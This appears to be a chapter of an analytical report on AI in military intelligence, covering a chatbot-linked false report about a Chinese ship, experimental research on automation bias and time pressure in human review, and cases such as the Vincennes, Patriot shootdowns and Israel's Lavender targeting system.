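### The sources' wider claims

CNN's sources also made broader claims, which are harder to assess than the story of the ship. One said that similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools spread through the government. The claim is plausible given how many people use the tools. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a seriously false report, 20 million prompts would lead to 20 such reports. But the source gave no number, and no other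 case has become public in similar detail.

Veteran intelligence officials, including some who broadly support military AI, said that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of CNN's sources said. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, added to the pressure in January 2026 when he published a strategy to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level.

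Several sources said younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. The sources may be right, but they offered only impressions. Younger analysts may also use chatbots more, which would lead to more chatbot-related mistakes even if they were as sceptical as their seniors. CNN's sources do not appear to have given this analyst's age.

Officials also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, and have no common standard for verifying the output. That would make mistakes like this one more likely to spread, because a reader in one command cannot assume that the author's command made the same checks as his own. The lack of a common standard does not show that this analyst's unit had no rules, and the analyst may have ignored a good one.

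Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* quotes a source familiar with military policy who was most worried about the choice of targets. The source said there is "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. In the ship's case, an analyst, the report's readers and the operation's commanders all stood between the chatbot and the boarding, and the error got past nearly all of them.

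### The official response

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon often declines to discuss secret operations, so it might have stayed silent whether CNN's account was right or wrong.

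Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that some Democrats in Congress had questioned the Pentagon about AI and battlefield errors. They did so before the story of the ship became public. If Congress takes up the case, the most useful documents to request would be the original manifest reporting, the chatbot's record of the conversation and each draft of the report. Together they could show what the chatbot was given, whether the analyst opened its sources, and whether a warning disappeared when AI rewrote the findings.

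## Do analysts trust the machine too much?

In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a machine even when the right answer is on the same screen. They also reject some correct advice. The participants have mostly been students, pilots, doctors and, more recently, army cadets. Research on military users' behavior is limited, as Kahn and colleagues point out, so any estimate of how much intelligence analysts over-trust triage software relies partly on studies of other groups.

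### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation for trusting the machine too much is that checking it takes effort. An analyst who doubts a machine translation has to find the recording, play it and perhaps ask a linguist, while accepting it takes one click. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, connect automation bias with people's general tendency to do as little mental work as possible. An earlier review, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found the bias in people who had a single task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Psychologists had previously thought of it mainly as a problem for people doing several tasks at once, such as pilots. Much intelligence work also involves a single task whose results are hard to verify.

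People may also credit the machine with better judgement than their own. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, people are less likely to question a system's accuracy once they believe it is right at least 70 per cent of the time. Such a system could still be wrong three times in ten. Romeo and Conti cite research showing that people who are confident in their own judgement, but know little about AI, may rely too heavily on a model that agrees with them. An analyst who already expects a brigade to move is therefore a poor check on a model that predicts the same thing.

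A third explanation is that analysts feel they share responsibility with the machine. People in groups often make less effort than people working alone. In one classic experiment, groups watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as individuals. An analyst may also make less effort when software, rather than a colleague, has already screened the day's calls, because she feels that a missed call is no longer entirely her fault.

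Attention also fades when a system is nearly always right. Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy went up and down. The comparison does not isolate accuracy, because the less steady systems also kept reminding people that they could fail. It does suggest that an agency could improve its software and gain less than it expected. Suppose a model mislabels 10 per cent of images, and analysts who are used to its mistakes catch four out of five of them. Wrong labels then remain on 2 per cent of the images. If a better model mislabels only 4 per cent, but its analysts have grown less watchful and catch two out of five, wrong labels remain on 2.4 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

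### Eighty students in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists measured these errors in flight simulations during the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier and others, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. The student had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map.

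Half of the students had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the computer could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight short flights, the computer handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
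|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the computer handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the computer failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of them. (Elsewhere, Skitka reports the first group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, which does not match a 41 per cent miss rate.) The wrong instructions caused even more errors. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, although the correct information was on the screen.

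The computer nevertheless improved the students' performance overall. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the events the computer got wrong, but not of all 100. The students gained about eleven correct responses where the computer was right and lost about six where it was wrong. They would have been better off without it only if each response lost had mattered about twice as much as each one gained. An agency should therefore ask how much harm the machine's errors do, as well as how often it helps.

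The students underestimated the computer. They guessed it was about 82 per cent reliable, when it was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions. They still relied on it too much, which is hard to explain by faith in the machine alone. They also followed the target no better than the other group, so they did not put the effort they saved into steering.

Students who said that the computer had allowed them to hand over responsibility tended to make more errors. The correlation was 0.66 for following wrong instructions and 0.44 for missing events, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This supports the explanation based on shared responsibility, but only 39 students answered, and because they answered after the flights, some may have been describing how they had just behaved. Skitka's text also contradicts her table on whether students who thought the computer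 less reliable made fewer errors or more.

### Pilots and doctors

Experienced professionals also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers exposed pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits to airline-style automation failures. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" seeing evidence they had expected but that wasn't there. In an inquiry into a mistaken intelligence report, an analyst might likewise say, sincerely but mistakenly, that she had checked the intercept, so a record of which files she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

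The most recent experiments are in medicine. In one, described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians looking for torn ligaments in knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those mistakes made up less than 2 per cent of all readings, compared with a gain in accuracy of about 9 percentage points. The results are worse when researchers look only at cases where the machine is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent.

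Some knowledge of AI may not be enough to keep people from trusting it too much. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which physicians who had completed AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent, and the others, whose advice contained no errors, scored 84.9. Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice, although the newsletter presents the difference as the effect of exposure to AI.

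Language models may also make people feel surer than they should. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. With the chatbot they felt more confident and found the work easier, even in cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Confidence rose without good reason in about a third of cases. The paper also cites evidence that automation bias is especially strong when cases are rare or ambiguous, and important intelligence is usually both.

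The effect of a heavy workload is less certain. Romeo and Conti consider mental overload one of the two most important causes, along with trust. But in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased these errors, though the researchers had expected them to. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing mistakes in the same experiment.

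### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Two surveys have tested automation bias with a military task. The larger one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), recruited 9,000 adults, a thousand each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. It appeared in a journal in 2024.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with time limits of ten or seven seconds. In the five harder real rounds, one of the features was completely hidden.

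After answering, the person usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The person could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, the person received no advice and the first answer stood.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and were most likely to do so when the adviser was a fully trained human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they preferred the algorithm to the human. Perhaps they thought an unfinished machine would still be better than a novice.

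How much people knew about AI also affected how often they changed their answers on an algorithm's advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into a single score, and estimated that people with the lowest scores would change their answers 20 per cent of the time. The estimate rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. By this account, an analyst who has had a one-day course could be more likely to trust the machine too much than one who has had none.

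The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The differences are small, and the statistical model explains almost none of the variation in people's decisions. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, so the estimate for the highest scores depends on few people. Only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

Changing an answer can also improve it. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They therefore also looked at changes that either corrected an error or introduced one. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of these changes were corrections for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is better evidence for the value of knowledge than the curve,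 because it shows people picking out good advice.

People who already trusted AI more than average changed their answers more often when told that the algorithm had been extensively tested, while those with less trust took little notice. An agency that publishes good test results may therefore mostly persuade analysts who already trust AI.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

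| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, adviser fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right AI advice (same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of change, 14 and 23 per cent, and do not explain the difference. The cadets changed their answers much less often by either count.)

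Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated than the public, meaning that their trust was closer to what the adviser deserved. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while more of the public agreed than disagreed. But the cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits.

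Most importantly, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets accepted wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The gap is probably real, although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes.

The reason for the gap is less clear. The cadets may have learned good habits at West Point, which teaches all of them about working with AI. They were also much better at the task. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, little better than guessing, and people who can't identify the aircraft have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022, and three more years of experience with AI might have made young civilians more wary by 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge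 has changed too little to affect the comparison, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

### From cadets to working analysts

The study is encouraging about young officers, but it is much weaker evidence about an analyst with a triage queue. The cadets' course director emailed 529 of them, and 236 volunteered for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. The survey took about 12 minutes, no lives depended on the answers, and no commander was waiting for them.

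The cadets' task was also unusually easy to check. In the rounds Kahn and colleagues used to measure automation bias, the cadets could compare the aircraft with the guide in seconds. An analyst may need hours to check a claim about a ship's cargo, and may not have access to the original intercept. If bias increases as checking gets harder, the cadets' rate of 8 per cent probably underestimates the bias in that kind of work.

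Ten rounds are too few for attention to fade, and an adviser that is wrong half the time is very different from software that has been right for months. The most worrying error in triage is one of omission, when nobody opens an important item. The survey could not measure omission errors because the cadets gave their own answers before receiving any advice.

Experience could have the opposite effect. An analyst who has studied one navy for ten years may notice a false claim that a cadet would miss. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers, which would help to show whether experience offsets the added difficulty of checking. They also note that staff may over-rely on AI because they are following their organisation's procedures. Testing individuals would not reveal this organisational fault.

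The Pentagon could collect better evidence from its own users, but in March 2026 Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official suggested that the hurry to deploy the models might explain this.

### When people ignore good advice

Refusing good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. On US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to show that more human control does not always improve safety. The rule makes sense because a launch, unlike most intelligence questions, is a narrow task that varies little.

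Triage may encourage algorithm aversion because it produces so many false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 intercepts, the queue held more than fifty false alarms for every relevant call. Relevant calls were still about nineteen times as common in the queue as in a random selection, so an analyst who ignored the queue and chose calls herself would find fewer relevant ones unless she could match that rate. Romeo and Conti add that failures, especially the first, can sharply reduce people's trust in a system, so one embarrassing false alarm might reduce an analyst's trust as much as fifty routine ones.

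Self-confidence also affects whether people take a machine's advice. In the nine-country survey, people who had got every practice round right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who had got none right. Giving the advice less weight is reasonable if practice scores reflect real skill, but it becomes a problem when an expert is just as sure of herself in a case outside her experience.

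Kahn and colleagues conclude that both cadets and the public were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, but their own counts make this doubtful. They say they examined only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. Yet 702 people with five easier rounds each, about 45 per cent of them with AI advice, gives roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, whether or not the algorithm agreed, and the analysis covers 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 519, and the analysis covers 516. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with people, who then had no reason to change their answer. If so, many of the supposed refusals came from people who were already right, and the true rate of aversion to the algorithm is unknown.

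The result about wrong advice is more robust. The cadets were better at the task than the public, so wrong advice probably contradicted a correct first answer more often for them, yet they still made fewer mistakes.

### Which remedies make people check?

Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's next experiment, which compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a supervisor has other work, so a reviewer with nothing else to do might have helped more.

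The same experiment tested reminders and training. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the computer's instructions had no effect. Students told that they could check the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group but still more than 40 per cent of the wrong instructions. This training did not reduce missed events, and Skitka did not report whether it also led students to reject more correct instructions.

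The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that concentrates on healthcare, lists accountability among the measures that can reduce it, according to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2026). But when Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people. A commander therefore can't expect to produce the same behaviour by telling analysts they are responsible.

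A warning about specific faults may do more. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring with AI, researchers told one group that the system made errors and another that they were responsible for the decision. In the first task, the warned group clicked on detailed information about 22 times on average, compared with 14 or 15 times for the group told they were responsible and 12 for people who received neither message. The warned group also spent longer on the details, 74 seconds instead of 48, but only about half as long on the more general information. The warning seems to have shifted people's attention without making them take longer overall. Each group had only about 30 people, individuals varied widely, and more clicking does not prove that people chose better.

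BrainFacts describes a similar hiring experiment, probably the same one, in which people also did better when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. A triage system could rate a call's telephone number separately from what the speakers said. If the call scored highly only because of the number, the analyst would know to check who owns the phone.

Goddard and colleagues' list also includes confidence levels that the system updates as it works, and giving people information instead of a recommendation. A system could tell an analyst that a vehicle has a long chassis and four axles, and leave her to decide whether it is a missile launcher. She would have more work to do, so she would probably get through fewer images. Displaying confidence takes almost no time, but it is useful only if the figures match how often the system is right. The nine-country survey shows what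 can happen if they don't. People changed their answers more often for advisers with extensive testing, although those advisers were wrong just as often as the rest.

Romeo and Conti found that explaining how a system reached its answer often makes people more willing to accept the system without making their decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti think designs that make people verify an answer themselves are more promising. The prescribing experiment's researchers were less hopeful, because such interventions had achieved little by the time they wrote. Skitka's "Verify" label suggests one reason, since a person can read a reminder and carry on. A screen that stays locked until the analyst opens the original recording would be harder to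 ignore, though she might still open it without listening.

Another remedy is to have analysts commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft surveys did this, and most people then kept their first answer. Because nobody saw the advice first, the surveys can't show how much the order helped. Committing early may also make people stubborn, so that they reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

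Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's output takes longer for some kinds of output than for others. An analyst who is going to listen to a flagged call anyway can write down her view in a few seconds before she sees the score. To judge a summary of two hundred reports in the same way, she would have to read the reports first, and she would then have little need for the summary.

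## What does time pressure do to human checking?

How well people check a machine's work depends partly on how long they have. In the earlier example, an agency's machine flagged 5,090 intercepts in a day. If ten analysts split them and each works eight hours without a break, they have about 57 seconds for each intercept.

An analyst who reviews forty calls in a shift spends 12 minutes on each. If ten analysts had to review all 5,090 intercepts in a shift, they would have about 57 seconds for each, which is too short to play a two-minute call to the end, let alone check the translation or find out who owns the telephone. If they kept to 12 minutes, they would review 400 intercepts and leave 4,690 unread. The agency could assign about 127 analysts to review them all at that pace, or raise the threshold and miss more of the important calls. Letting analysts skim would require neither change,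 and the agency could still report that a person had reviewed every item.

### What the reviewer catches

A human review is worth little unless the reviewer finds the machine's errors. The share she finds is her catch rate:

errors left = machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 5 per cent of the outputs in a batch of 1,000 are wrong and an analyst catches 80 per cent of the errors, 10 errors remain. If she catches only 20 per cent, 40 remain. An inspector who asked only whether a human had checked the batch would miss this difference.

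The formula assumes that the checker never rejects a correct output. If she catches 80 per cent of the errors but also rejects 3 per cent of the correct outputs, she introduces about seven new errors for every ten she removes.

Skimming can be a reasonable choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst who spends five minutes on an item catches 80 per cent of errors, and one who spends a minute catches 20 per cent. In one shift the team of ten could skim 4,800 items and leave about 192 errors, or check 960 items carefully and leave about 10. If the other 3,840 items go out unchecked, they contain another 192 errors, so the careful checking has gained nothing. If the agency holds them back until somebody has time, it releases about 10 errors instead of 192, but only a fifth as many items. Skimming is therefore hardest to justify when unreviewed items can safely wait.

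Formal methods of analysis may not keep people who are in a hurry from becoming entrenched in a belief. One well-known method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, has analysts test each piece of evidence against several explanations. Skiadas (2025), in *AI and ML as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, writes that such techniques often fail to prevent entrenchment in experiments, and gives time pressure as one of the reasons.

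### An experiment with a thirty-minute limit

AI can also give people more time to think by finding relevant material faster. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested this on German soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence. After they excluded one of the 30 participants for technical reasons, 14 had an AI tool and 15 did not.

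The soldiers had to brief a commander on the April 2017 sarin gas attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing at least one article for each answer, and five minutes to rate how likely various statements were and how confident they felt.

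The tool, deepCOM, answered questions and showed its sources, shortened the articles, and marked names, places and dates. The other group used the same screen, but with an ordinary keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Seven experienced analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the standard.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Effect size | p-value |
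|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 0.007 |
| Average distance from the experts' probability ratings | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.7 | 0.047 |
| Average distance from the experts' confidence ratings | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.2 (slightly worse with AI) | 0.64 |

The effect size is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference. An effect of 1.1 is large, but with so few people the true effect on scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9. The p-value for probability ratings is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

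The tool helped most with questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area. Nitzl and colleagues found no clear benefit for questions that needed a longer argument, and conclude that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous. This matters because analysts need help most with ambiguous material.

Two of the questions were deliberately misleading. One was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". The tool's search got both wrong because it always found a passage that could pass for an answer. An analyst who asks which enemy units are preparing to cross a border needs a tool that can report when there are none.

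The experiment did not measure over-reliance, and Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied the tool's wrong answers. However, the group with AI scored higher on all but one question, so it must have done better on at least one of the traps. Some of those soldiers had therefore either checked the tool's answer or not asked for it. Three soldiers also stopped using the automatic tags after noticing mistakes, such as people labelled as places. Those mistakes were obvious at a glance, unlike a plausible but false answer.

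People can score better on average with a tool and still rely on it too much, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did. A soldier who gains eight points because the tool finds articles quickly, and loses two because she believes its wrong answers, is still six points ahead. Every point counted the same in this experiment, but a commander might care more about whether another country had joined the attack than about all the other questions together.

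The experiment also can't show how time pressure affects checking, because both groups of students had the same 30 minutes. Researchers would have to give some people the tool and plenty of time, then compare how often they and the people with 30 minutes accepted its wrong answers. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the tool could save time, because the experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. But the group without AI also finished in 30 minutes, and the experts were writing the answers used to score everyone else.

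The soldiers also worked on only one scenario, with news articles and no intercepts or images. They had just fifty articles, few enough to manage with a keyword search, so the tool might help more with thousands. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper declares no conflict of interest.

To write a summary, deepCOM mostly deletes parts of the original sentences instead of rewriting them, because in earlier versions the model added facts from its training when it paraphrased. This could make checking faster, since an analyst can compare a shortened sentence with the original in seconds, but she would still have to watch for deleted caveats.

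### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In air defence, people may have only a minute or two to check a machine's output. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an F-14 fighter.

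This may have been closer to a misreading, although Kahn and colleagues present it as a crew rejecting a correct identification. Aegis supplied the altitude and the code, and people had to draw the conclusion. The US Navy's inquiry suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. If so, the crew expected an attack and believed that the data showed one, rather than considering the machine's answer and deciding against it.

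The crew had time for the most important check, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, because comparing two altitude readings takes only a few seconds. But the large displays did not show this, so someone had to work it out from successive readings during a gun battle. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than an extra minute.

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew accepted that classification. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

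According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had prepared them to react quickly and trust the system, and had put less emphasis on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew could not know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

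Friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so a large share of the Patriot's alarms could be false, as can happen when a system searches for rare intercepts. A crew that knew this would have had reason to doubt an alarm even before looking at the screen, without using any of the time available for checking.

Under time pressure, people sometimes disregard correct data from a machine and sometimes accept its errors. The crew of the Vincennes followed their expectations against correct data and shot down an airliner. The Patriot battery's crew accepted a wrong label, as their training had led them to do, and shot down a Tornado. An order to trust the computer might have prevented the first shootdown but would not have prevented the second.

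### Twenty seconds for each name

Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, is the best-known case of hurried review in intelligence work. +972 and Local Call revealed it in April 2024, after their reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. At one point the list of possible targets had as many as 37,000 names.

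One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Longreads' extract *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) also reports that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen somebody. They knew Lavender made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all.

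A precision of 90 per cent is high for triage, but at that rate 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged would be wrongly flagged. The accounts do not establish how many of those 3,700 the army attacked, and Lavender's recall is unknown.

The most serious weakness of the reported check was that officers listened only for a male voice. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes an officer whom +972 calls B., who said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a suspect had passed his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". The check would have caught a phone that now belonged to a woman, but almost none of the errors B. described as usual, because those involved other males. Giving officers more time to listen for a male voice would not have fixed this.

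B. also said that officers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system". He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

### Israel's denial and later reporting

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected much of this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders had to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

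Most of the statement is about rules and procedures, while B. described what he did. Both could be true if officers broke the rules or commanders relaxed them. The two sides contradict each other more directly on whether Lavender makes predictions. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, supports +972 on this point. It is based on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three people familiar with the systems told Dwoskin that Lavender scored how likely a person was to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing address or phone number.

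Her findings on review time are more mixed. In the version of her article that the NZ Herald republished, vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But she also reports that at the start of the war the army cut the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier told her that some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said, as B. had, that at certain times they had to confirm only that the target was male.

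Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation to support their view that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The investigation is good evidence that 20-second reviews were not universal, but it does not show that B.'s account was false. He described his own work at one stage of the war, and the range of three minutes to five hours covers buildings as well as people. The most likely explanation is that checking varied a great deal between units and weeks, and some of it was almost worthless.

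| Claim about Lavender | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It scored people by how likely they were to be militants | +972's and Dwoskin's sources agree; the IDF denies using such a system |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a target | One officer's account of his own work |
| Every review lasted only seconds | Contradicted by Dwoskin's range of three minutes to five hours |
| Some officers checked only that the target was male | Sources in both investigations; contrary to the rules the IDF describes |
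| About 10 per cent of the people it marked were errors | Unnamed officers; no published test |

Kahn and colleagues' point about commanders affects which remedy would work. Training might help an analyst who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one whose superiors have told him to confirm only the target's sex. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the cause is probably a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tiredness.

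Faster tools can also produce accurate results that don't address the relevant question. Soldiers used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with pictures of suspected Hamas members. A soldier told Dwoskin that the matches appeared accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

Senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish an algorithm's recommendations from those based on human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told her. A commander with ten minutes for twenty targets would want to spend most of that time on the doubtful ones, but he could not identify them from these reports.

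### Who sets the deadline?

Sometimes the enemy sets the deadline, as when a missile is incoming or a mobile rocket launcher may drive away. In other cases the deadline comes from a planned number of strikes, the size of the staff or a commander's timetable, and the military can change it. Even when the final decision has to be quick, people can often do part of the checking in advance.

| Decision | What limits the time | What people could check earlier |
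|---|---|---|
| Whether to fire at an approaching missile | The missile's flight | How often the system mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles |
| Whether to strike a mobile launcher | The launcher's next move | How well the model recognises that type of vehicle |
| Whether to attack a listed person at home | How long he stays there | Who he is, and who uses his telephone now |
| Whether to strike a building on a list | The commander's timetable | What the building is, and who is usually inside |

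Most of Lavender's errors, as B. described them, belong in the third row. According to +972's sources, the army preferred to attack suspects at home because they were easier to find there, and used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to detect when they arrived. The strike might have been urgent once a suspect arrived, but officers could have checked who was using the telephone as soon as Lavender put its owner on the list.

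The number of staff does not explain a 20-second check either. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre early in the war. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or 41 minutes per soldier. Spending an hour on every name would have taken each soldier about fifteen eight-hour shifts. These figures are rough, because the soldiers also had to vet buildings and do other work, and would have had to recheck some names as new intelligence arrived. They still suggest that the army could have spent far more than 20 seconds on each name if it had accepted fewer strikes in the first weeks.

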